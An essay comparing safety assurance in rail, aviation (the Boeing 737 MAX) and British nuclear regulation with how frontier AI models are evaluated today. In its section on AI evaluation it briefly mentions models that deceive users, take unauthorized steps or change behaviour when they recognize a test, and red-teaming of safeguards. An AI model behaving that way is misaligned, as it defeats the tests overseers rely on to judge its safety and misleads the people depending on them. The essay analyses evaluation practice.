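# Whether AI safety evaluation can become as credible as safety assurance in transport and critical infrastructure

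## What safety assurance is and how AI is evaluated today

Safety assurance means producing and checking evidence that justifies confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aircraft makers, railway operators and nuclear companies must do this before their products enter service, and someone other than the maker examines the result. AI evaluation is younger and narrower. It uses tests and analysis to measure what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards work. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, run most of these tests themselves.

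Safety assurance uses measurements, such as those from an evaluation, to reach a conclusion that people can reasonably act on without ever seeing the test data. A passenger relies on such a conclusion when boarding a plane, as does an insurer when covering it. Moving from measurement to assurance requires better tests, as well as arrangements for who writes the standard, who examines the results and who can refuse permission. Most of the terms for these arrangements can be explained using the example of a train door.

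### A door that passed its tests

*Passenger trapped in a train door and dragged a short distance* (2014), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), shows how a product can meet its standard and still be dangerous. On 5 June 2013, a passenger at Newcastle Central station in England reached out to board a train as its doors were closing. The doors shut on her wrist, but the control system registered them as closed and locked, and the train pulled away. She had to move alongside it for about 20 metres before it stopped, and was severely bruised.

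ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines the basic terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a door that can lock on a limb without sensing it. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. For the door, the probability depends on how often people reach in as it closes, how often the sensor misses them, and whether anyone can still prevent the injury. The guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level a society accepts in a given context, so a safe door may still carry some risk.

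Risk estimates can change greatly with their assumptions. In 2010 the train's operator, First TransPennine Express, calculated that its fleet of 51 trains would kill someone by trapping and dragging them about once in 26,600 years. After the accident it recalculated the risk for the same doors and got once in 16 years. The earlier calculation assumed that only one trapped passenger in 100 would fail to pull free, and that staff had a tenfold better chance of noticing in time than the later calculation assumed. RAIB judged the later assumptions more appropriate, since nobody had test data to support the earlier ones.

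Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, or that a stated claim is true. The British standard for train doors specified two tests. A door closing on a bar of 30 by 60 millimetres, about the size of a wrist, had to reopen, ease its force, or let the bar be pulled out with no more than 150 newtons (about the weight of 15 kilograms). A thinner bar, about the size of an open hand, had to come out with no more than the same force. The Newcastle door passed the manufacturer's obstruction tests after the accident, and the doors reopened as designed when investigators held a standard bar square to them. But when a wrist pushed the soft rubber edge sideways, the sensor in that edge moved out of the way. By then the control system had switched off the sensor in the opposite edge so that the two door leaves would not detect each other. Depot staff showed investigators that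 a correctly working door could lock on an adult man's wrist.

Requirements validation checks whether the safety requirements are the right ones and cover the hazards. In aviation, SAE's *ARP4754A Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2010) lists it separately from verification of the design. Validation is harder than verification because no test criterion exists for a hazard nobody has thought of. RAIB's *Serious accident at West Wickham station* describes a train door that closed unexpectedly and fast if a passenger pressed the open button during one particular interval of less than a second. Neither the train's owner nor its operator knew the door could do this.

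### Who does the checking

A product's maker can check it (first-party checking), its customer can check it (second-party), or a separate organization can check it (third-party). Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements, whoever carries it out. Certification is the formal decision at the end, when a regulator or authorized body declares that the product meets the required standard.

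The Newcastle door had all of these. Siemens, the manufacturer, tested it and wrote risk assessments. First TransPennine Express, the customer, had its own staff working on the train's introduction. Interfleet, an acceptance body, checked the train against railway standards and issued certificates, and the government's railway inspectorate had to approve the design.

They also knew about the flaw. In October 2004 Interfleet's engineering acceptance manager put his hand between the doors of a related train with the same rubber edges, and many of them trapped it. Those doors had passed the tests in the standard, so Interfleet felt it could not withhold the certificate, and the manager instead wrote up his concerns for Siemens and the inspectorate. A government inspector then found that the sensors could miss his hand too. He still accepted the design, citing other safety features and the check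 that staff make before departure, which the conductor at Newcastle skipped. Siemens had already built many of the trains. ISO/IEC rank safe design first among ways to reduce risk and information for users last, because people may not follow instructions.

The outside checker was competent and found the problem nine years early, but believed it had no grounds to refuse. The inspectorate had the power to refuse and did not use it, so it is not obvious that more checkers would have helped.

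An audit covers more than a product test. A qualified outside party systematically examines a company's claims, systems and practices against a standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verifying particular claims from evaluating systems and organizations, and want auditors of AI companies to do both. An auditor of the door program would have examined the manufacturer's and operator's hazard records, where RAIB found no entry for this flaw.

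### Prescribing a design or setting a goal

Some safety rules specify what the maker must build. The United States rule for doors on new passenger trains names an industry design standard and requires a key or similar device to activate the control panel. It also requires an interlock that cuts traction power while a door is open, unless the door is under a crew member's direct control (FindLaw's copy of the federal code). An inspector can check each requirement in turn. The government had outside help with the wording. A railroad advisory committee recommended the language and a public transportation association provided the design standard, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2015).

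Other rules set a goal and leave the maker to argue that its product meets it. British law works largely this way. It requires companies to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means they must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The maker's argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of Britain's nuclear plants submit safety cases to the regulator, which judges each one individually, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*.

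Most regimes mix prescriptive and goal-setting rules. The American door rule also requires a failure analysis, and obstruction detection "sufficient" for both small and large objects, which leaves room for interpretation. Prescriptive rules are quick to check but only as good as their writers' knowledge of the hazards. Goal-setting rules suit a new technology better because nobody has to know the right design in advance, but they need a judge who understands the product nearly as well as its maker does. Compliance with them can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2010 First TransPennine Express rated the trapping risk tolerable, a rating that holds only where further measures would be grossly disproportionate in cost. RAIB found no evidence that the company had considered any.

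### How a company evaluates a frontier AI model

Developers train a frontier model on enormous quantities of data rather than writing its behavior line by line, and even they often do not fully understand its inner workings. The model has no detailed specification like the one for a door, so evaluators run experiments to find out what the training produced.

Capability tests give the model tasks, such as answering expert questions in virology or finding and exploiting a software flaw, and score the results. Testers want to learn the most the model can do, so they give it tools and repeated attempts. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. High scores can also be hard to interpret. Brundage and colleagues point to contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training data, and to doubts about whether a benchmark measures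 what its name suggests.

Behavior tests measure what the model tends to do, such as whether it deceives a user or takes unauthorized steps. Evaluators usually build an artificial situation and watch how the model acts, which works less well if the model recognizes the test and changes its behavior. In red-teaming, testers check the safeguards by trying to persuade or trick the model into giving help it should refuse. How much they find depends heavily on their skill, so a week without a successful attack doesn't show that more skilled testers, or the same testers with more time, would also fail.

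How the results affect a model's release depends on the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast these with risk thresholds, which they consider more principled because they would state directly how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold could require that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Risk thresholds are difficult to apply because tests of a model can show what it is able to do, but calculating the risk also requires estimates about attackers and defenses that those tests don't provide.

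Companies attach different consequences to similar findings. Behrens and Özcan compared company policies in late 2024. Under its policy, Anthropic would halt both development and deployment of a model that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI, at a roughly comparable threshold, would hold back deployment but continue development. Both companies have since revised their policies.

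After testing, the company adds safeguards where its framework calls for them, decides whether to release the model, and publishes a system card, which describes the tests and their results. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that any paying user has. They worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and system cards sometimes left out the evaluators' methods or even their names. In November 2026, *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) still described the companies as having considerable power to define both the risks and the terms of scrutiny.

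### Five questions for any regime

Regulated industries differ so much in their technology that comparing their tests directly says little. It is more useful to ask the same things of each:

1. Who sets the standard?
2. Who produces the evidence?
3. Who checks it, and who pays them?
4. Who can stop the product?
5. How do accidents change the rules?

An evaluator's independence matters because outsiders can rarely repeat the test. Suppose two laboratories run the same test on the same door and both report a pass. If one of them would lose its largest client by reporting a failure, its report is less credible, even if its engineers did everything right. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for doubting self-assessment in AI. Developers may fail to foresee how their systems will cause harm, especially when groupthink sets in, and they are judging the safety of a product while racing to sell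 it. Outside evaluators don't have that conflict of interest, but they often lack the access they need. The way they are paid can also create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard, which showed what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

Accidents do not always lead to quick safety improvements. The United States made approval of medicines before sale mandatory after a single drug, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937. Train door safety in Britain has improved more slowly. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's (RAIB) *Summary of learning* (2026), door systems still cannot always detect thin trapped objects, and investigators keep finding staff who treat the interlock light as proof that nobody is caught. In 2024 a train at Ealing Broadway in London dragged a passenger about 12 metres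 by the hand. RAIB is a capable, independent investigator, but it has been repeating its recommendations on this hazard for years.

Credibility also differs from safety. A model that only its developer has tested may be safe, but outsiders have poor grounds for believing it. The Newcastle door trapped people even though it had a genuine certificate from an outside body. Financial auditors call a version of this problem the expectations gap. The public takes a clean audit to mean there is no fraud, while the auditor promised much less. Good answers to the five questions make it more likely that somebody finds a danger and acts on it, but they cannot make up for a standard that misses the hazard.

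### What the mature regimes share

Behrens and Özcan, writing for the research organization Centre for Future Generations, compared four industries that can harm the public and have well-developed ways of managing that risk.

| Industry | How authorities express acceptable risk | What the company must produce | What continues afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | United States: reactor core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years; France: once in 100,000; Britain: ALARP | Safety analysis or safety case | Inspections and updated safety analysis |
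| Food | Limits on pesticide residues and daily chemical intake | Plans identifying hazards and the points in production that control them | Inspections, often with private audits |
| Medicines | Benefit to patients must outweigh risk | Laboratory studies and clinical trials | Monitoring of side effects in patients |
| Aviation | United States: critical system failures below one in a billion flight hours | Technical assessments and design documents | Audits and continuous safety management |

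Although these industries measure risk differently, they divide responsibility in much the same way. Public authorities decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to prove that they stay within that limit. The same rules apply to every company of the same type in a country. Authorities keep inspecting after approval, and in most of these industries they can withdraw a license. Behrens and Özcan saw the reverse in frontier AI in late 2024, when companies defined acceptable risk for themselves and governments examined a model if its developer let them. New laws in the European Union and some American states have begun to change that.

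The comparison cannot show which of the shared features made these industries safer, because the authors chose industries with mature regimes. They also acknowledge that no other sector resembles advanced AI in all its key features, and stress that the acceptable level of risk is a judgment about trade-offs that calculation cannot settle. A legislature could pass a law taking that judgment, and the final decision on release, away from AI companies. The aviation figure would be much harder to copy. Engineers can defend a claim about one failure in a billion flight hours because they can break an aircraft into parts whose failure rates they know something about. Nobody has comparable rates for the ways a frontier model might cause serious harm.

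## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

To sell a new airliner in the United States, a company needs a type certificate for the design from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies designs for Europe, and for decades the two agencies accepted most of each other's findings. The figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is associated with an American rule, 14 CFR 25.1309, which covers the systems and equipment on large airplanes. Testing has not demonstrated this figure, although it is easy to assume that it has.

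### How a function gets its safety requirements

The 737 MAX accidents came from a function that trims the horizontal stabilizer, so this kind of function is a good example. The stabilizer is the small wing at the tail. A motor tilts it to move the airplane's nose up or down, and software can run the motor without any action by the pilots.

The manufacturer's engineers first ask what would happen if the function failed to act or acted at the wrong moment. For example, a stabilizer that moves fully nose-down soon after takeoff could kill everyone on board. The engineers then assign each failure to one of five severity classes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on complying with 25.1309, gives a maximum frequency for each class. DO-178C, the software standard that the FAA and EASA both recognize, bases the amount of checking software needs on the same classes.

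| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed frequency per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet (with independence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the airplane | 1 in a billion | A | 71 (30) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 (18) |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 (5) |
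| Minor | Slightly smaller margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 (2) |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

The rule says that a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to happen during the combined working lives of all airplanes of that type. The rule gives no number, but the FAA first attached numbers to such phrases in 1982. It still generally considers a calculation alone insufficient evidence for the most severe class of failure.

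The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If the stabilizer software took its input from one sensor, and a false reading could crash the airplane, the design would violate the rule even if the sensor was very reliable. A second sensor helps only if the two fail independently. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they have no common cause, such as a shared power supply.

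The requirements therefore depend heavily on how a failure is classified. Moving a failure from catastrophic to major makes its permitted frequency 10,000 times higher and removes the rule that no single fault may cause it. It also reduces the analysis required. Catastrophic and hazardous failures normally need a detailed study, while a design review and a good service record are usually enough for a major failure in a familiar kind of system.

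The class has a similar effect on the software. DO-178C's objectives include testing the program against each requirement and tracing each line of source code to the requirement it serves. Some objectives must be met "with independence", which means that the person who checks an item is not the person who wrote it. From level A to level C, the number of objectives falls only from 71 to 62, but the number that need an independent check falls from 30 to 5, so a lower class mostly reduces independent checking. Even at level A, the checker may be a colleague at the same company.

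DO-178C also takes the requirements largely as given. *Explicate '78*, which the NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) wrote for the FAA, spells out the safety argument that the standard leaves implicit and finds that it depends on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. If those requirements are wrong, even well-built software will implement the errors.

Federal law lets the FAA delegate some of this checking to people in industry. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees, called an Organization Designation Authorization, has approved documents and test results on the FAA's behalf. During the MAX program the unit had roughly 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45 staff. Delegating is reasonable because the people who built a flight-control computer usually understand it best. The FAA is supposed to keep the new and critical items for itself, but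 it can do that only if it knows which items those are.

### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it survives n hours of testing without a failure is e^(−λn). After a clean test, the engineers want the highest failure rate that the result still leaves plausible. By convention they take the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

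e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system runs for n hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. A bound of one failure per billion hours therefore requires about three billion failure-free hours, which is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for one airplane, or more than 340 years for a thousand airplanes.

AI testers face the same statistical limit. If a model refuses all 10,000 harmful requests in a test, they can put its failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. If users made a million such requests a day, that rate would still allow up to about 300 harmful answers. The bound also holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, and they may not, because people who want a harmful answer try different wordings until one works.

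Two papers from 1993 examined whether the limit can be avoided. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Waiting for its first failure would take more than a million years when testing one unit, and 114 years when testing 10,000.

Butler and Finelli then tried the available shortcuts. One is to track how a program improves as engineers remove bugs and extrapolate the trend. Using data from six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that kept each program from meeting the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

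Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote on each output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, the chance of failure in any given hour could be as high as 1%. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. One likely reason is that some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly.

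Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, analysed the problem in terms of degrees of belief. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for some period without failing should give even odds that it will run that long again without failing. To give even odds of a billion more hours without failure, an observer must already have seen a billion, or have had strong reasons for confidence beforehand. A good development method is one possible reason, but the confidence it can provide is limited. If the last ten products of a method all met the target, an observer who began with no opinion should assign an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will too.

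Littlewood and Strigini did not think the target absurd. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of a single such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. They objected to setting a target and then accepting software without showing that it met the target. They also noted that the aviation figure excluded software faults.

Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that engineers can now simulate far more hours of operation. That still leaves doubt about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They thought their basic message still held.

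### What aviation relies on instead

Engineers show that hardware meets very low failure targets mostly through its architecture. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, a fleet in service can establish that rate fairly quickly. Two such sensors, if they fail independently, will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers calculate this small probability by multiplying larger ones that they can measure, and they draw fault trees to find the combinations of failures that matter. The method works because the parts fail in known ways, such as wear, short circuits and leaks. The results are still approximate because component data are rarely precise, so the FAA accepts a result within a factor of three of the target for the two most severe classes of failure.

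Software has no comparable failure rate, so certification relies on development discipline instead. DO-178C offers no guidance on models that predict software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available models "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Level A requires more careful work than level C, but nobody knows how many failures the extra care prevents. Littlewood and Strigini called this an insufficient substitute for evidence. Some practitioners have used the same argument to defend the standard, saying that if nobody can demonstrate the failure rate, certifying without it was the right choice. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the industry could at least have collected data on which practices work, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

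Service history provides much of the remaining evidence of safety. Manufacturers change proven designs gradually and may cite the record of similar equipment if they can show that it is similar. Airlines and regulators keep monitoring the fleet after approval.

The crew is the last protection. A manufacturer may rely on pilots to handle a failure if they will notice it and have time to act without an excessive workload. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate how often pilots will respond incorrectly. A safety analysis that uses failure rates can therefore also depend on a pilot response for which no error rate has been calculated.

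### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The first 737 flew in 1967, and the FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to the original type certificate. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which in some maneuvers made the nose rise more easily than the handling rules allowed. To comply, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) became too large.

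The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, needed both a high angle of attack and a high g-force to activate, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests showed a handling problem at low speed as well, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The airplane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight, so after these changes one false reading was enough to activate it. If the pilots corrected the stabilizer movement, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

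Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure. Its engineers assumed that pilots would feel the nose drop, correct it within seconds and, if it kept happening, switch off the motor that moves the stabilizer, using a procedure that all 737 pilots learn. On that assumption, the failure would increase the pilots' workload but kill no one, so relying on a single sensor was acceptable. If Boeing had classified the failure as "catastrophic", the design would have been prohibited by the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

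The evidence for the assumption was weak. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested it in a simulator by moving only the stabilizer. In a real sensor failure, the control column also shakes to warn of a stall, and false airspeed and altitude alerts appear, so the crew must sort out several apparent emergencies at once. A Boeing test pilot who faced an MCAS fault in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic, according to the House transportation committee's final report of September 2020.

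The FAA approved the MAX without fully understanding the final version of MCAS. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing's certification documents had never presented MCAS as one complete function. Information about it had reached separate FAA groups in fragments. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training about how widely MCAS operated. The manuals given to airline pilots did not explain the system. Boeing also had a financial stake in the training decision, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per airplane if the MAX required simulator training.

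On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the airplane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then reminded pilots of the procedure for switching off the motor. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

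On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Its crew did switch off the stabilizer motor, but the airplane was flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer's hand wheel against the force of the air. When they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The software had worked as specified on both flights. The accidents fit the finding in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) that failures of modern aircraft come from problems in the requirements, not in verification.

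### Which independence failed

Boeing's certification had plenty of checks, but the MAX lacked a well-informed person outside the program to judge the hazard class and the assumption about pilots behind it. Boeing made those judgments, and Boeing employees carried out much of the FAA's review. The independence DO-178C requires between the engineer who writes the code and the engineer who verifies it did not address this gap, since the code had no relevant bug.

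In a 2016 internal survey that the House committee published, 39% of the responding members of Boeing's delegated unit said they had perceived undue pressure. But delegation was probably not the only problem. FAA staff also worked on the MAX, and a fully independent reviewer with the same incomplete information might have given the same approvals. The FAA had ample grounds to refuse approval but did not know enough to use them, whereas the outside body that checked the train door at Newcastle knew about the flaw and thought it had no grounds to refuse.

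The independence of foreign regulators from the FAA worked better. They had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the MAX, but they could still ground it on their own. China did so on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and EASA followed on 12 March. The FAA, which had the closest ties to the manufacturer, grounded it on 13 March. A country with one AI regulator, even one modelled on the FAA as some reformers propose, would not have this backup unless other countries kept the ability to assess AI systems themselves.

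### Winning back confidence

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. In Boeing's revised design, MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates once per event, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training. EASA conducted its own review and test flights before clearing the airplane in January 2021, two months after the FAA, and asked Boeing to develop another source of angle-of-attack data.

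Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an airplane's flight path without a pilot's command. It still allows the FAA to delegate work to a company's own unit, but the FAA must approve the unit's individual members. The FAA must also review and validate the assumptions about human behavior itself, the step that went wrong on the MAX, before it delegates findings on a critical design feature.

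The FAA carried part of the act into its 2024 guidance. A manufacturer that relies on a crew response should now verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. If the crew cannot be expected to do so, the manufacturer has to change the system or the task. The agency revised 25.1309 the same month, in a final rule published in the Federal Register (2024). An advisory group had recommended changes to that rule in 2010, 14 years earlier and long before the crashes.

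The MAX returned to service before confidence in Boeing recovered. The FAA had stopped letting the company issue the certificates that clear each new MAX to fly, and restored only part of that authority in September 2025. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. A month later, a group of experts convened under the 2020 act reported that Boeing's managers and workers saw its safety culture very differently, and that members of the delegated unit could still face retaliation.

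Aviation could recover because investigators had flight recorders, the FAA could ground every American MAX on the same day, and engineers could isolate the fault and test a fix. Data from the first crash had already pointed to the false sensor reading and the repeated nose-down commands, but the fleet flew for another four months because the regulator still assumed that pilots would respond correctly.

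### Machine learning in aircraft

Regulators are now deciding how to certify machine learning, which doesn't fit DO-178C well. An engineer cannot trace each number in a trained neural network to a requirement, and the network has no catalog of failure modes as a valve or a sensor does. Testing alone is limited too, because n independent tests without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

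The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The agency plans to gain experience with AI where a failure would do little harm before it considers more critical functions.

EASA has gone further toward making rules. In November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, for three months of public comment. According to Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It also includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA presents the proposal as aviation's response to the European Union's AI Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety.

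It is still a proposal. Bailey reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would write the general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. By the end of April 2026, the second proposal had not appeared in EASA's public list, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*.

The agency's technical thinking is ahead of its rules. In a concept paper open for comment until August 2026, EASA (2026) described three levels of AI. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 cooperates with one, and level 3 is "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. This draft is the first to explore level 3, and it also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

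Under the present rules, it is hard to see how a manufacturer could certify a learned system as the sole controller of something like the stabilizer, where one error could destroy the airplane. The same is true of a critical system that keeps learning in flight, because each change would weaken the evidence used to approve it. A more promising approach is to use conventional software to limit what the learned component can do, so that its failure would be classified as less severe.

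The other way to keep the class low is to have a person catch the learned component's mistakes, and both of EASA's lower levels keep a person in the loop. Safety then depends on how quickly and reliably that person reacts. Boeing misjudged how pilots would react on the MAX, and the FAA still does not think anyone can quantify such reactions.

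## Safety cases for nuclear and offshore plant, and their failure in the Nimrod accident

Aviation authorities give manufacturers fairly detailed rules for showing that an airplane is safe, but Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) mostly sets goals and leaves the operator of a plant to argue in a safety case that it meets them. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to 1965, when the nuclear industry adopted it in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Other British industries adopted it after their own disasters, most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people. AI companies have begun to use it too.

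### Permission to run a reactor

Nobody may build or run a nuclear power station in Britain without a site license. The license carries 36 standard conditions, several of which concern the safety case. Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Others require a written justification before the operator builds, modifies, commissions or dismantles a plant. Condition 15 requires periodic review, in practice a full reassessment about every ten years.

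A safety case is a hierarchy of documents, with a summary at the top and calculations and test results at the bottom. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, calls for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. An operator might claim, for example, that the fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal running and foreseeable faults. The argument explains why particular experiments and calculations support that claim, and the evidence is their results. At the design stage, much of the case states what the operator intends to show. By the time the plant runs, the case must contain the proof, along with the operating limits and maintenance that the proof depends on.

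ONR enforces all this by withholding consent. An operator needs its agreement at set points, such as the start of construction or the restart of a reactor after a major maintenance shutdown. In 2018, inspections of one reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland found about 370 cracks in the graphite bricks of the core, more than the 350 allowed by the safety case. The reactor stayed off for more than two years while its operator, EDF, prepared a case for running with more cracks. In August 2020 ONR let it run for about six months. ONR never had to prove that the cracked core was dangerous, because EDF had to show that it was safe. The inspectors' guide likewise advises anyone writing a safety case to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe".

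Operators pay most of ONR's costs, much as a company pays its auditor, but an operator who dislikes ONR's conclusions cannot hire a different regulator.

### Design basis events, risk targets and ALARP

Analysts begin by listing the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, a failed pump or an earthquake. The ones that the plant must withstand with a comfortable margin are its design basis events. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) is the standard against which inspectors judge the result. As a rule, the design basis includes any fault in the plant likely to occur more than about once in 100,000 years, and natural hazards as severe as those expected once in 10,000 years. Engineers analyse these events on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They then compare the radiation dose to someone outside the site with a limit that rises as the event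 gets rarer, from 1 millisievert for the more frequent faults to 100 for the rarest. (A British resident receives nearly 3 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources.)

The plant should meet these limits through several layers of protection, each as independent of the others as practicable. ONR also says in its principles that no one should have to intervene during the first 30 minutes of a fast-acting fault. By contrast, Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX relied on pilots to respond within seconds.

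Design basis analysis considers events largely one at a time, whereas probabilistic risk analysis covers the ways in which a starting event and later failures could combine. If a fault happens once in ten years and the reactor's protection system fails to respond once in 10,000 demands, that sequence leads to an accident about once in 100,000 years. A full analysis adds up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences, many of them much more complicated.

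Inspectors use nine numerical targets to help judge the totals. Most have an upper level, above which ONR would normally find the risk unacceptable, and a lower one, below which its inspectors stop pressing for improvements. For a member of the public near the site, the levels for the yearly risk of death from an accident are one in 10,000 and one in a million. For the yearly risk of an accident that would eventually kill 100 people or more, they are one in 100,000 and one in 10 million. This approach owes much to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, which recommended that the safety authorities publish their views on acceptable risk. According to ONR, they did so in 1988 by comparing nuclear risks with others that society bears in return for benefits.

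An operator that meets the targets must also reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It has to list the options for reducing risk and explain why it rejected any. For example, a modification might cost £1 million and cut the yearly chance of an accident that would kill 50 people from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Over 20 years it would prevent 50 × 0.00009 × 20 = 0.09 deaths on average. If analysts value each death prevented at £2 million, the benefit is £180,000, ignoring contaminated land and other losses. The cost is more than five times the benefit, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the modification. Under ALARP the operator may still have to make it, because it can refuse only if the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit. British guidance has suggested factors of roughly two to ten, rising with the risk.

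The figures used in such calculations can be poor. ONR warns its inspectors about impressive probabilistic analyses that rest on too little data and serve to justify doing nothing. It has also seen unsupported assumptions, such as two safety systems being far enough apart to survive the same fire, treated as fact a few chapters later. Some operators write the ALARP argument after they have chosen the design.

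### Two lines of evidence for software

A computer-based protection system must pass two examinations. The first, of "production excellence", checks whether the supplier specified, built and tested the system to good modern standards and compensated for any weaknesses in that process. In the second, called "independent confidence-building measures", a separate team checks the finished software, preferably with different methods, and assesses the test program. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) guides inspectors on both. This separation is stronger than in aviation's software standard. EDF Energy (2012) included statistical testing among these measures for the reactor design intended for Hinkley Point C. This means running the software on a large random sample of simulated emergencies.

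Even with both lines of evidence, British practice is to treat with great suspicion any claim that a single computer-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If the operator wants the once-in-ten-years fault from the earlier example to cause an accident no more than once in 10 million years, the protection must fail at most once in a million demands. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing would take three million simulated emergencies without a failure, or more than 28 years at five minutes each. Showing a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 failure-free tests, or about 104 days.

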